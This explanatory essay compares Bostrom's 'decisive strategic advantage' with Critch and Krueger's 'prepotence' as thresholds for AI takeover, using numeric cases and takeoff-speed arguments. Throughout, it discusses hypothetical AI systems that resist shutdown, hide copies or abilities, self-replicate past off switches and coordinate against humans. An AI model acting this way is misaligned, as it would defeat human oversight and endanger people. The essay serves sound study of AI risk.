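# Decisive Strategic Advantage and Prepotence as Thresholds for Dangerous AI Power

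## What do "decisive strategic advantage" and "prepotence" mean?

*Decisive strategic advantage* and *prepotence* are terms from the study of risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Each describes a level of power at which humanity, or most of it, could lose control of its future. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined decisive strategic advantage as an advantage over all rivals large enough for an actor, whether a company, a state or an AI system, to dominate the world. Andrew Critch and David Krueger introduced prepotence in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). An AI system or technology is prepotent if all of humanity, acting in full agreement, could not stop its effects on the Earth.

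Both terms relate to *AI takeover*, in which AI systems rather than humans make the decisions that settle humanity's future. A takeover could happen in very different ways. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a range from a single system that cooperates at first and then suddenly seizes control to a slow handover in which AI replaces people across the economy, politics and society. The terms also relate to *power concentration*, in which one person or a small group gains extreme power, here with the help of AI.

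### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom came to the idea by asking how the speed of AI's *takeoff*, its rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, would affect the number of powers that remained at the end. In *Superintelligence*, he called a takeoff fast if it took hours, days or weeks, and slow if it took many years or decades. (Usage has since changed, and *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an online essay on the history of the term, counts a takeoff of months to years as slow.) In his fifth chapter, he asked whether the leading AI project would get so far ahead that it could "dictate the future", or whether many projects would advance together, with none in a position to rule. Katja Grace highlights the quoted phrase in *Superintelligence 7*, her 2014 notes for a reading group on the book.

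By his definition on page 78, a project has a decisive strategic advantage when its technology and other strengths reach a level "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

Leading a market or a region falls well short of a decisive strategic advantage, and the ability to destroy may too. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* says that domination can require much more than a credible threat of destruction, since the dominant actor may also have to be safe from attack, both now and later. The entry adds that the advantage depends on the actor's situation, so a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An actor's weapons and abilities therefore cannot show whether it has a decisive strategic advantage unless one also knows what everyone else has.

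Bostrom wrote of projects, but other writers apply the term to any actor, and often to states. Amadori and colleagues, who survey expert opinion on where AI is heading, describe a position strong enough for "overwhelming military and economic dominance over the rest of the world", and much of the argument they report concerns a race between superpowers. Any holder must be able to act as a single unit. Grace gives the case of an AI program whose copies are together worth more than the combined efforts of the rest of humanity, but whose maker has sold them to customers all over the world. Nobody in this case has a decisive strategic advantage, because the copies work for different customers.

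It also matters who directs the holder. Bostrom distinguished the group that builds a system from the group whose wishes control it. In his example, the Manhattan Project, scientists and engineers built the atomic bomb, but the US military controlled them, and the military answered to an elected government.

Bostrom then asked whether a project that gained such an advantage would use it to suppress its competitors and form a *singleton*. He had proposed this term years earlier, and *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

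The idea of a singleton is broader than world government. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and so would a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom even counted a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on everyone else. All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as ending an arms race that no participant can safely leave alone. In his account, singletons can be good, bad or neutral. Bad ones worried him because they would have no outside competitors or alternatives. When a single state ruins itself, by contrast, its rivals overtake it, some of its people emigrate, and reformers can look abroad for a better model.

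A world is *unipolar* if one actor holds dominant power and *multipolar* if several actors hold power and none dominates.

A singleton could form without anyone first gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom thought that support for one might build gradually, or follow a catastrophe such as a war fought with weapons of mass destruction. An actor could also have the advantage and not use it. His example was the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and may have had, or been able to gain, a decisive military advantage. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts that some senior officers wanted to strike the Soviet Union while the American lead lasted, but President Eisenhower balked at the number of people who would die.

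Bostrom expected a superintelligent AI to show less restraint than a human organization. People seldom risk everything they own for a chance at more, and conspirators have to worry that a smaller group among them will turn on the rest. An AI system that is a single unified agent may have neither inhibition.

The same essay proposes adding willingness to the definition, so that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage only if it has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own, while its own development continues. For example, a terrorist group might be willing to release an engineered disease that kills 99 percent of humanity and spares a chosen few, but a democratic state would not, so the disease gives such a state no usable advantage. This definition is sensible for judging one weapon held by one known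 government. It works less well as a warning threshold for AI, because governments change and nobody may know what an AI system would be willing to do until it has done it. Bostrom's definition, which separates ability from will, is more useful for that purpose.

### Prepotence

Critch, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger, of the Montreal institute Mila, wrote for AI researchers who wanted to know how their work might affect the risk of human extinction. They needed a term for dangerous power that would still apply if AI took an unexpected form. They call an AI system or technology prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that meets two conditions.

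The transformation must be at least as great as the one humanity has brought about so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A computer worm that nobody could ever clear from the internet would be unstoppable, but it would not meet this condition because it would not transform the planet on that scale.

The transformation must also be unstoppable. No group of humans alive at the time could halt or reverse it, "even if every human in the collective were suddenly in unanimous agreement" that they should. If people fail to stop a technology only because governments quarrel or because companies profit from it, the technology is not prepotent. Critch and Krueger add that altering the transformation does not count as stopping it, so people might still be able to steer a prepotent technology towards one result rather than another.

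Two terms in the definition are broader than in ordinary speech. An "AI system" is any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, which need not cooperate or come from the same maker, so a group of systems can be prepotent as well as a single one. "Deployment" includes the moment when a system already in use becomes prepotent. Critch and Krueger imagine a company that runs a powerful online system for developing machine-learning software. The system lacks one key ability. Another group then publishes an open-source algorithm, and the system learns about it, acquires the missing ability and becomes prepotent, although no single team set out to build a prepotent AI.

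Critch and Krueger deliberately left intelligence out of their definition of prepotence. Much earlier writing on AI risk had started from *superintelligence*, which Bostrom described as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Critch and Krueger objected to starting there for two reasons. An AI would not need to surpass humans in nearly every field to threaten human survival. And Bostrom's case that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seemed to them to assume that AI systems behave roughly like rational agents with goals. One of his arguments, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. That argument gives little reason to expect the same behavior from a technology that is not pursuing anything.

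They suggest three kinds of ability that might be enough instead:

- *Technological autonomy.* A system that outdoes the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals could build prepotent systems, or could expand its own activities until humans were as helpless before it as other animals are before human industry.
- *Replication speed.* Machines that copied themselves and consumed the Earth's resources too fast for anyone to intervene would be prepotent. A virus can kill a large animal in this way without being cleverer than the animal; it only has to get past the immune system.
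- *Social acumen.* A system might persuade or manipulate nations into ceding control of their resources, suddenly or by degrees. As evidence that words can have effects on such a scale, Critch and Krueger cite the part that one man's speech and writing played in bringing about the Holocaust.

Replication makes their case best. Technological autonomy, as they describe it, is already most of the way to superintelligence.

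CHAI, Critch's centre, called prepotence "a property weaker than superintelligence" and likely to arrive sooner when it announced the report in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020). Prepotence does require less mental ability, but it is defined by a system's effects on the world, while superintelligence is defined by its intellect. A superintelligent system that its makers could still switch off would not be prepotent. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a commentary on the report, raises the question of whether such a system could exist but does not settle it.

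Critch and Krueger place prepotent AI between a narrower category and a wider one, *transformative AI*. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that precipitates a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Prepotent AI is transformative AI that people cannot stop once it is deployed. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that Karnofsky's definition only roughly fits the first clause of theirs. He requires a change on the scale of one such revolution, while they require one that matches everything humans have done to the Earth.

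The narrower category is *misaligned prepotent AI*, or MPAI. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent AI misaligned if its deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. They chose extinction as the threshold because people can agree on what it is, and largely agree that it is bad, whereas lesser catastrophes are more open to dispute. Their sense of "misaligned" is therefore very narrow. Most writers call an AI misaligned if it pursues ends that its developers or humanity would reject. A prepotent AI that kept every human alive in permanent confinement would be misaligned in that common sense but would not be MPAI.

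Each category is a subset of the one before, so a system can enter them only in that order, though it may enter two or all three at once. After deploying a transformative AI, people may still be able to undo what it does. Once it is prepotent, they cannot, but they may be able to influence the direction of the change. Once it is an MPAI, they can no longer prevent their own extinction.

### From power to harm

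Neither definition mentions harm. A decisive strategic advantage is an ability, and its holder might never use it, or might use it to found a fair world government. Prepotence describes what would happen if someone deployed a technology, so an undeployed system can be prepotent without having changed anything. Even after deployment, the definition implies only that people have lost the power to stop the change, and they might like the result. In a podcast interview that *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes, Critch said one can imagine a powerful system "looking after you, but not letting you control it".

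In the same interview, he warned that if humanity loses control of the knobs, it runs the risk that they end up in the wrong position. The definition of prepotence doesn't include harm, but Critch and Krueger connect the two in their Human Fragility Argument. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and temperature, pressure and radiation within narrow limits, while machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. Most ways of transforming the Earth would therefore kill people but leave machines running, and a prepotent AI, by definition, transforms the Earth on a global scale. Each way the planet could become unlivable may be improbable, but there are a great many of them. So if nobody tries to keep a prepotent system safe for humans, its deployment would probably be fatal.

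The argument depends mainly on that last condition. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrarily generated prepotent AI to an arbitrarily generated planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But developers do not choose their systems at random, and they have good reason to want to survive. Critch and Krueger leave open how much developers' care would improve the odds, and there is evidence on both sides. Some research on industrial accidents holds that catastrophic failures are to be expected in complex, tightly coupled systems, while other research finds that well-managed organizations have run hazardous operations for decades without incident. A prepotent AI, though, would have to stay safe indefinitely. Critch and Krueger doubt that anyone needs to take that risk, since people could build highly beneficial AI that they can still stop.

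## How do the two thresholds differ, and can one be crossed without the other?

An AI system can be prepotent without any actor having a decisive strategic advantage, and the reverse is also possible, because the two concepts differ in who holds the power, who opposes it, how well the opponents work together, and what the power achieves.

| | Decisive strategic advantage | Prepotence |
|---|---|---|
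| Who or what has it | One actor, such as a company, a state or an AI system | An AI system, a collection of AI systems or a technology, with or without goals |
| Who the opponents are | All rivals, including their AI | All humans alive at the time |
| How well the opponents cooperate | As well as they really would (though the definition leaves this open) | Perfectly |
| What it achieves | Rule over the world | A change to the Earth that people cannot stop |

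The thresholds differ in who can cross them, which matters most when many actors share power. A group can have a decisive strategic advantage only if it acts as one. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the example of an enforceable treaty that sets up a single international AI project and punishes countries that break away. The countries' collective leadership would then have the advantage. A group can be prepotent without acting as one. In Grace's example of an AI program whose copies work for different customers all over the world, nobody has a decisive strategic advantage, but the copies could still be prepotent together if people could no longer stop their combined effect on the Earth.

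To have a decisive strategic advantage, an actor must be able to overcome its rivals' AI systems as well as its human opponents, whereas prepotence depends only on humans' ability to resist. A second powerful AI system therefore makes it harder for the first to dominate the world, but it also gives people another system to stop. Critch and Krueger expect powerful systems to multiply because, once one person or organization can delegate work to a powerful AI, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, its makers will want to sell copies, and other research groups will want to reproduce it. These pressures make it less likely that one actor will rule everyone, but they don't help humans stop AI as a whole.

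In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales uses a distinction from political philosophy that helps clarify what the power achieves. Power *over* people is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, while power *to* do things is the capacity for a broad range of actions. If one party has illegitimate power over another, the other party has lost something. But one party's power to do things can benefit others. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and influential, and the patients gain too.

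A decisive strategic advantage is power over everyone else, whereas prepotence requires only the power to change the Earth. Machines that copied themselves until they had used up the planet's resources would be prepotent without ruling anyone. Such power can still deprive people of a great deal because, as Bales points out, anyone who changes the world changes the conditions in which others have to live.

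A decisive strategic advantage is only an ability, so an AI that could conquer the world but would leave it as it is has the advantage without being prepotent. Philosophers disagree about how much such unused power matters. Bales describes a view on which an actor dominates people as soon as it has illegitimate power to control them, even if it never uses that power. On that view, everyone else loses something as soon as an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, even if the AI changes nothing on Earth.

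### Four cases with numbers

Four made-up cases show how an AI can cross one threshold without the other. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any writer cited here. Each number represents a side's power, meaning everything that helps it get its way, including weapons, money, industry and skill. A side prevails if it has at least twice the power that its opponents mobilize against it. If neither side does, the result is a stalemate. In each case, the AI would transform the Earth on the scale that prepotence requires unless somebody stopped it.

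The numbers measure power, which differs from intelligence. *Superintelligence 8*, Grace's notes on the sixth chapter of Bostrom's book, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis's objection to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power.

**A rogue AI and a divided humanity.** An AI that nobody controls has a power of 40. Humanity has 100 but mobilizes only 15, perhaps because governments distrust one another or because few people know what is happening. Since 40 is more than twice 15, the AI can dominate the world, so it has a decisive strategic advantage. It is not prepotent, because humanity could stop it by mobilizing all 100.

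The AI has this advantage only because humans are disunited. If humanity mobilized 25 instead of 15, the same AI would need 50 to prevail and would no longer have a decisive strategic advantage. Humanity would have to mobilize at least 80 to defeat it.

Critch and Krueger describe a similar situation with "extinctive" AI, which would lead to human extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point. But they classify extinctive AI as prepotent and then set it aside. A system like the rogue AI, which people could stop altogether but don't, would count as transformative but not prepotent.

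A hypothetical state has a power of 70, most of it from an AI that obeys the state's leaders. The rest of the world has 30 and mobilizes all of it. The state needs 60 to prevail, so it has a decisive strategic advantage.

The AI is not prepotent, because prepotence depends on what humans could do if all of them, including the state's leaders, agreed, and those leaders can switch the AI off. But they do not want to, so their ability to do so does little to protect people in other countries. Prepotence is meant to identify humanity's loss of control over AI, so it does not cover cases in which a few humans keep control and everyone else loses it, as in an AI-enabled coup.

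Bales's *disenfranchisement*, in which humans lose their influence over the shape of civilization, has the same limitation. He does not count a world run on the whims of a human dictator as disenfranchisement, because a human would still be shaping it.

Suppose ten AI systems that nobody controls each have a power of 30, and humanity has 100. Any one system that tried to dominate the world would face the other nine and all the humans, who together have 370. It would need twice that, 740, so no system has a decisive strategic advantage. Neither does humanity. But the ten systems together have 300 to humanity's 100, so even a united humanity could not stop them. They are collectively prepotent, though possibly none of them wants to rule anything. A self-sustaining economy of machines could be an example.

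If each system had a power of 4 instead of 30, the ten together would have 40, and a united humanity could stop them all. No actor would be dominant in either case. Prepotence here depends on AI's total power relative to humanity's, whereas a decisive strategic advantage depends on how the total is divided.

Adding up the ten systems' power also assumes that people have to deal with all of them at once, which would leave only 10 units of human power for each. If nine systems stood by while humanity used all 100 units against the tenth, humanity would win, and it might be able to defeat the others the same way. The outcome therefore depends on whether the systems would defend one another, and whether people have enough time to deal with them one by one before the damage is permanent. If the ten went beyond defending one another and acted as a single actor, they would have 300 units against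 humanity's 100, and would jointly have a decisive strategic advantage as well.

**One overwhelming AI.** If a single AI has a power of 500 and humanity has 100, the AI could dominate a united humanity, and humanity could not stop it. The AI therefore crosses both thresholds, and it would still cross both if humanity were twice as strong. People usually imagine Bostrom's superintelligence this way, far ahead of everyone else after a fast takeoff, which may be why it is easy to treat the two thresholds as one.

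### Winning and holding out

As the rule about twice the opponents' power shows, an AI must be able to defeat its opponents to have a decisive strategic advantage, but to be prepotent it only has to avoid defeat while it goes on changing the Earth.

Suppose a single AI has a power of 60, a united humanity has 100, and each side needs twice the other's power to prevail. Humanity would need 120 and the AI would need 200, so neither can prevail. The AI cannot rule the world, but people cannot stop what it is doing. If its activities are large enough, it is prepotent. Prepotence is therefore the lower of the two thresholds when both are measured against the same united opponent.

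An AI can become prepotent without getting stronger. The rogue AI with a power of 40 is not prepotent when humanity has 100. If a war among humans cut humanity's power to 70, a united humanity would fall short of the 80 it needs, and the same AI would become prepotent. Critch and Krueger describe a version of this for misaligned prepotent AI. Humanity's capacity to control or survive a technology might fall after its deployment, for example because a conflict destroys resources or people's ability to coordinate. If the technology did not adjust, it could become deadly to humanity.

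### Actual and potential opposition

Whether the rogue AI has a decisive strategic advantage depends on how we read Bostrom's definition, which requires an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". The AI qualifies if it only has to overcome the resistance that others would actually mount, which is 15, but not if it must also be able to overcome the strongest coalition they could form, which is 100.

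The word "complete" favors potential opposition. So does the EA Forum entry's point that a dominant actor may have to be safe from future attacks, not just present ones, since divided enemies may later unite. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, he counted an AI as having one only if its ability substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. That is close to measuring an AI against a united humanity, though the superpowers are ways of getting a decisive strategic advantage, not part of its definition.

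A takeover, however, only has to overcome the resistance it actually meets. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes capabilities that an actor can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from covert ones that others could neutralize if they knew about them. Its example of a covert capability is an AI laboratory's secret drone swarm. If potential opposition counts, the swarm doesn't give the laboratory a decisive strategic advantage, because a fully informed world would disarm the laboratory, but the laboratory might still be able to use the swarm to seize power.

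Actual opposition is the better measure for a threshold meant to warn of danger, because counting potential opposition would class the rogue AI as harmless on the basis of a worldwide alliance that will not form. But the measure should include opposition that would arise later, once people had seen what the AI was doing. An AI that defeats opposition of 15 will still lose if it then faces an alarmed humanity with 100. It has a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's full sense if it uses its first victory to disarm everyone else before they can unite.

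If a decisive strategic advantage is judged by potential opposition instead, it comes very close to prepotence when the holder is the only powerful AI. Humans could not stop an AI that could defeat all of them acting together, so it would be prepotent unless it chose to leave the Earth largely as it was.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky thinks people should already worry about misaligned AI if it could defeat the combined forces of the entire world, meaning that it could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His test has the same opponent as prepotence, a united humanity, but it requires conquest, so it is stricter than either concept needs to be. The rogue AI and the AI with a power of 60 would both fail it, although the first could still take over and the second could still be unstoppable.

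Prepotence is also ambiguous about united humanity, because its definition stipulates that people agree but not how much they know. If an AI has hidden copies of itself, people who unanimously want to be rid of it may still be unable to find them. Critch and Krueger consider systems that conceal the breadth of their abilities, so that developers deploy them without realizing that they are prepotent. The most natural reading seems to be that unanimity gives people a common purpose but no new knowledge or skills. On that reading, a weak AI that hides well can be harder to stop than a strong one that people can easily find.

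### Does humanity's own AI count as human power?

People's ability to stop an AI depends partly on their tools. These include computers, factories and missiles, and presumably AI systems that do what people tell them. It is hard to say which systems those are, and the answer can determine whether an AI is prepotent.

Suppose that 60 of humanity's 100 units of power in the rogue AI case come from AI tools, and that the rogue AI has 40 units of its own throughout. If the tools work, a united humanity has 100 units against 40 and stops the rogue AI. If the tools stop working during the conflict, humanity has 40 against 40 and cannot stop it. If the tools join the rogue AI, it has 100 against 40 and can dominate even a united humanity.

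Writers on takeover disagree about which of these outcomes to expect. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticizes a widely read scenario with an ending in which AI destroys humanity. He objects that one side gains extraordinary abilities while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities stay about the same. This seems inconsistent to him because the scenario also includes cures for cancer and even aging, along with mind uploading, by 2029. He grants that some of his proposed defenses would be unrealistic to deploy soon in today's world, but argues that people in a world with such technology would have better defenses too.

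Bales makes a similar point about AI systems that use force. People would fight back with whatever AI they controlled, and even less sophisticated systems could reduce the attacker's advantage. If several powerful AI systems were competing, humans might be able to ally with some against others. An AI facing these risks might do better to trade with people than to attack them.

Karnofsky is less hopeful. He argues that having many AI systems in many hands does not protect people if the systems have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them. In his view, "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". Such coordination would also undermine Buterin's reply, because people would depend on AI to develop and run many of their new defenses, and AIs working against them could withhold those defenses or build bad ones.

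Much therefore depends on whether AI systems would take sides separately or all together. Systems with different makers, training and tasks might well oppose one another. But copies of a single model, or models trained in nearly the same way, could share the same faults and turn against people at the same time, so ten of them may offer little more safety than one.

If seven of the ten uncontrolled systems side with humanity, the balance is 310 to 90, and the human side prevails. Six allies would also be enough, at 280 to 120, but five would produce a stalemate, at 250 to 150. In such a world, a small change in the number of friendly systems could decide whether people keep any control.

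Defeating the three dangerous systems would still leave humanity dependent on the continued cooperation of its seven allies. Those allies would have a combined power of 210 against humanity's 100, so people could not stop them if they later turned hostile.

For this reason, an AI should count as human power only if people can redirect it, replace it or switch it off without its consent. Such an AI adds to what humans can do, whereas an ally they can't control in these ways may save them only for as long as its goals lead it to. This condition also fits Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotence, which refers only to what humans can do. On this view, the ten systems are prepotent even if seven of them are friendly. But the seven can prevent any of the other three from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, because that requires superiority over all rivals, human or not.

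### Can an AI with an off switch be prepotent?

The state's AI is not prepotent, because its leaders can switch it off. But an AI with a working off switch can still be prepotent if turning it off would not let people stop or reverse its *effects*.

An AI might release self-copying machines or build a successor that has no off switch. Turning off the original would not stop them. Critch and Krueger warn that a simple procedure for suspending activity and powering down might work well on many ordinary systems, then one day fail on a misaligned system that had already made and started copies of itself. They leave open what it means for an AI to "bring about" the actions of another AI that it built. It makes sense to count the successor's effects when judging whether the first system is prepotent, because people deciding whether to deploy that system need to know whether they could undo the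 result.

Whether a transformation is unstoppable also depends on timing. If people can halt it halfway, it is not unstoppable, even if they can never repair what it has already done. If the AI finishes before anyone intervenes, only reversing the change would help. To intervene, people must know in time that they need to. Critch and Krueger quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who worried in 1960 about machines whose action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the information to intervene before it is complete.

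Pressing the switch can be dangerous even when it would work. A car or an aircraft that suddenly loses its controller may crash, and people could die if an AI managing a city's electricity grid shut down at the wrong moment. Critch and Krueger therefore want research on *handoff*, in which a system passes control safely to humans or to other AI systems. Handing a car over to one driver is fairly simple, but the same methods might fail for an automated air traffic control system, where many people might have to coordinate at once.

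An AI that ran most of the world's food and power supplies would not be prepotent if people could still shut it down, even if billions would die as a result. The definition covers only what people are able to do, not the consequences of doing it. Almost nobody would say that people controlled such an AI, so classifying it as not prepotent is too reassuring. The classification would become more misleading over time if people forgot how to do the AI's work themselves.

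Some systems have no single off switch. Critch and Krueger note that the internet has no owner and would be hard to shut down by legitimate means. The ten uncontrolled AI systems could also be hard to shut down, even if each ran on computers that somebody could unplug.

Finally, the AI may resist shutdown if it is not *corrigible*. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down, even though an agent with goals would normally have reasons not to. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky accepts that the ability to unplug servers would make a takeover harder, but he expects that a large population of AI systems could find some way to protect themselves from shutdown, especially if the systems people relied on for help were taking part.

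This possibility could quickly change the verdict on the obedient AI. Suppose it supplies 60 of the state's 70 units of power and the state's own people supply the other 10. If the AI stops obeying and the switch does not work, all humans together have 40 units against its 60. That is too little to stop it, so the AI has become prepotent without getting any stronger. It does not have a decisive strategic advantage, because it would need 80 units to dominate them. The state, left with 10 units, has lost its own decisive strategic advantage.

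## How far ahead must one actor be to gain a decisive strategic advantage?

The lead that an actor needs depends on how fast AI is improving. A project three months ahead of its rivals may have only a slightly better product if progress is slow, but overwhelming superiority if it is fast. Bostrom therefore considered how long takeoff would last together with how far apart the leading projects would be when it began.

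### Takeoff speed and the gap between projects

The lead an actor needs depends on how long takeoff lasts. Suppose the second-best project is six months behind the best. If takeoff lasts a week, the best project finishes before the second starts, and then has almost six months without a comparable rival. If takeoff lasts twenty years, both projects are in takeoff for nearly all of that time, and others have time to join them. A takeoff of several months or a few years could leave the best project with or without comparable rivals.

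Bostrom considered a fast or medium takeoff likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. He described a system's rate of improvement as optimization power, the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by *recalcitrance*, the difficulty of improving it. Grace's notes on his fourth chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, describe a "crossover" point, after which much of the effort comes from the AI itself and each improvement makes it better at finding the next one. Bostrom expected faster improvement both for this reason and because he thought recalcitrance would probably fall. Grace doubts that the argument holds.

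The first project to reach the crossover starts to accelerate before its rivals do, so its lead in ability can become enormous even if its lead in time stays the same. A six-month lead means an advantage of about 19 percent when capability doubles every two years, but a factor of 64 when it doubles every month. Bostrom therefore thought that the leading project might gain a decisive strategic advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast" (quoted in a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence* on the Productivity Readers blog). The summary adds that a machine that became strongly superintelligent months before any other might have time to deal with potential rivals and establish a singleton.

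This reasoning is strongest for the period after the crossover. Before then, most of a project's progress comes from other people's research, hardware and software, which its rivals can also use.

### The 30-year lead

Skeptics of Bostrom's picture expect something more like the Industrial Revolution, with steady growth spread over many projects that trade with and steal from one another. They often cite the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thought the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. They argue that the leader in such a world would always have rivals only slightly weaker than itself.

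Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, accepted Christiano's picture but not the skeptics' conclusion. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he estimated that even if the future went as Christiano expected, there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI could gain such an advantage.

His argument starts from military history. He borrows the Elo rating from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 percent of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above Poland, and also above the entire world of around 1910. He thinks that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Steamships with iron hulls had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and those ships were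 obsolete about a decade later.

Kokotajlo infers that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world. No power ever got that far ahead, and the few leading ones kept each other in check. But if progress runs 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years' worth of change takes only 0.3 to 3 years. A lead of that length should then be enough, and such leads are fairly common in technology.

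Kokotajlo imagines the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910 with its army, factories and trained pilots. A laboratory with ideas 30 years ahead of its time would have to build all of that, while others could see it doing so. The comparison therefore supports his conclusion better for a whole country than for a single project, unless AI speeds up construction as much as it speeds up research.

His arithmetic also contains an error. In his sample scenario, the leader's one-year lead shrinks to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress. At 10 to 100 times the speed of the industrial era, six months correspond to 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as in that era.

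### Public and hoarded ideas

Many people objected that to get so far ahead, a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project either publishes or hoards the ideas it discovers, so it can use all the public ideas plus its own hoard.

Suppose that 1,000 ideas are public, the leader has kept another 100 secret, and the runner-up has kept another 10 secret. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and the runner-up 1,010. Dozens of other projects may together discover far more than the leader does, but the leader can use everything they publish without sharing its own secret ideas. If a project with more ideas also finds new ones faster, the leader's secret stock grows faster than the runner-up's. The leader can therefore pull further ahead of each rival while producing only a small part of the world's research.

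For this to work, the leader has to keep its secrets and fund its work. Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times as common just because technology was advancing that much faster, since the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. He also pointed out that AI companies often went years without a profit, and that DeepMind was then costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

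England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise, which suggests that a technological lead can be hard to protect. Kokotajlo replied that an entire economy leaks far more than one AI project does, and that a project would need to keep its secrets for only a few years.

### Kokotajlo's mistake

A few months after publishing the argument, Kokotajlo realized that it had a serious flaw. He had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

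Suppose the world produces 100 ideas a year at the industrial pace. A 30-year lead is then 3,000 ideas. If the pace rises to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 3,000 ideas are a three-year lead, as Kokotajlo said. But a firm that is three years ahead before the speed-up is only 300 ideas ahead, and the world can reproduce those in less than four months at the faster pace. To stay three years ahead, the firm must keep ten times as many ideas to itself.

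| Ideas the world produces each year | Lead from 3,000 hoarded ideas | Lead from 300 hoarded ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 years | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| 10,000 | 0.3 years | 11 days |

Kokotajlo had assumed that a firm could carry its three-year lead into the period of faster progress. He illustrates the error with two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This corresponds to a world in which projects share nothing with each other. If 90 percent of the first car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind represents public research, which speeds up every project.

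The same thing happens with ideas. Suppose the public pool grows by 1,000 ideas a year, the firm hoards another 100 a year, and its rivals hoard nothing. After five years, the firm's lead has grown from 300 ideas to 800, but measured in time it has shrunk from three years to less than ten months. At that rate, the firm would need 27 years from the start to accumulate the 3,000 ideas that once made up a 30-year lead.

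The mistake does not rule out a decisive strategic advantage, because when the world produces ideas faster, the firm can also hoard them faster. If the public pool grew by 10,000 ideas a year and the firm hoarded 1,000 a year, it would reach 3,000 in 2.7 years. The firm's share of research matters just as much. Kokotajlo still thinks that a corporation would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. If such a firm kept 300 of every 1,000 new ideas, it would need nine years to reach 3,000 if the world produced 1,000 ideas a year, but only about eleven months if it produced 10,000. Both estimates are optimistic for the firm, since they assume that no rival hoards ideas or rediscovers what the firm has hidden.

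Other forces could lengthen a lead. A leading firm attracts talent and investment, collects more data from its users, and can lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Kokotajlo also thinks leaks and spying will speed up less than technology does, and he says a decisive strategic advantage is "probably" more likely this time than in the past. But he concedes that his corrected argument supports nearly the opposite conclusion from the original. The more widely takeoff is spread among projects, the less likely any of them is to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He has since focused on points of no return, which can arrive before anyone has such an advantage.

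### Firms and states

Christiano's disagreement with Kokotajlo was narrower than it first appeared. In a remark quoted in Kokotajlo's review, Christiano agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less time as progress accelerated. But he doubted that a smaller entity, such as a corporation, could do it.

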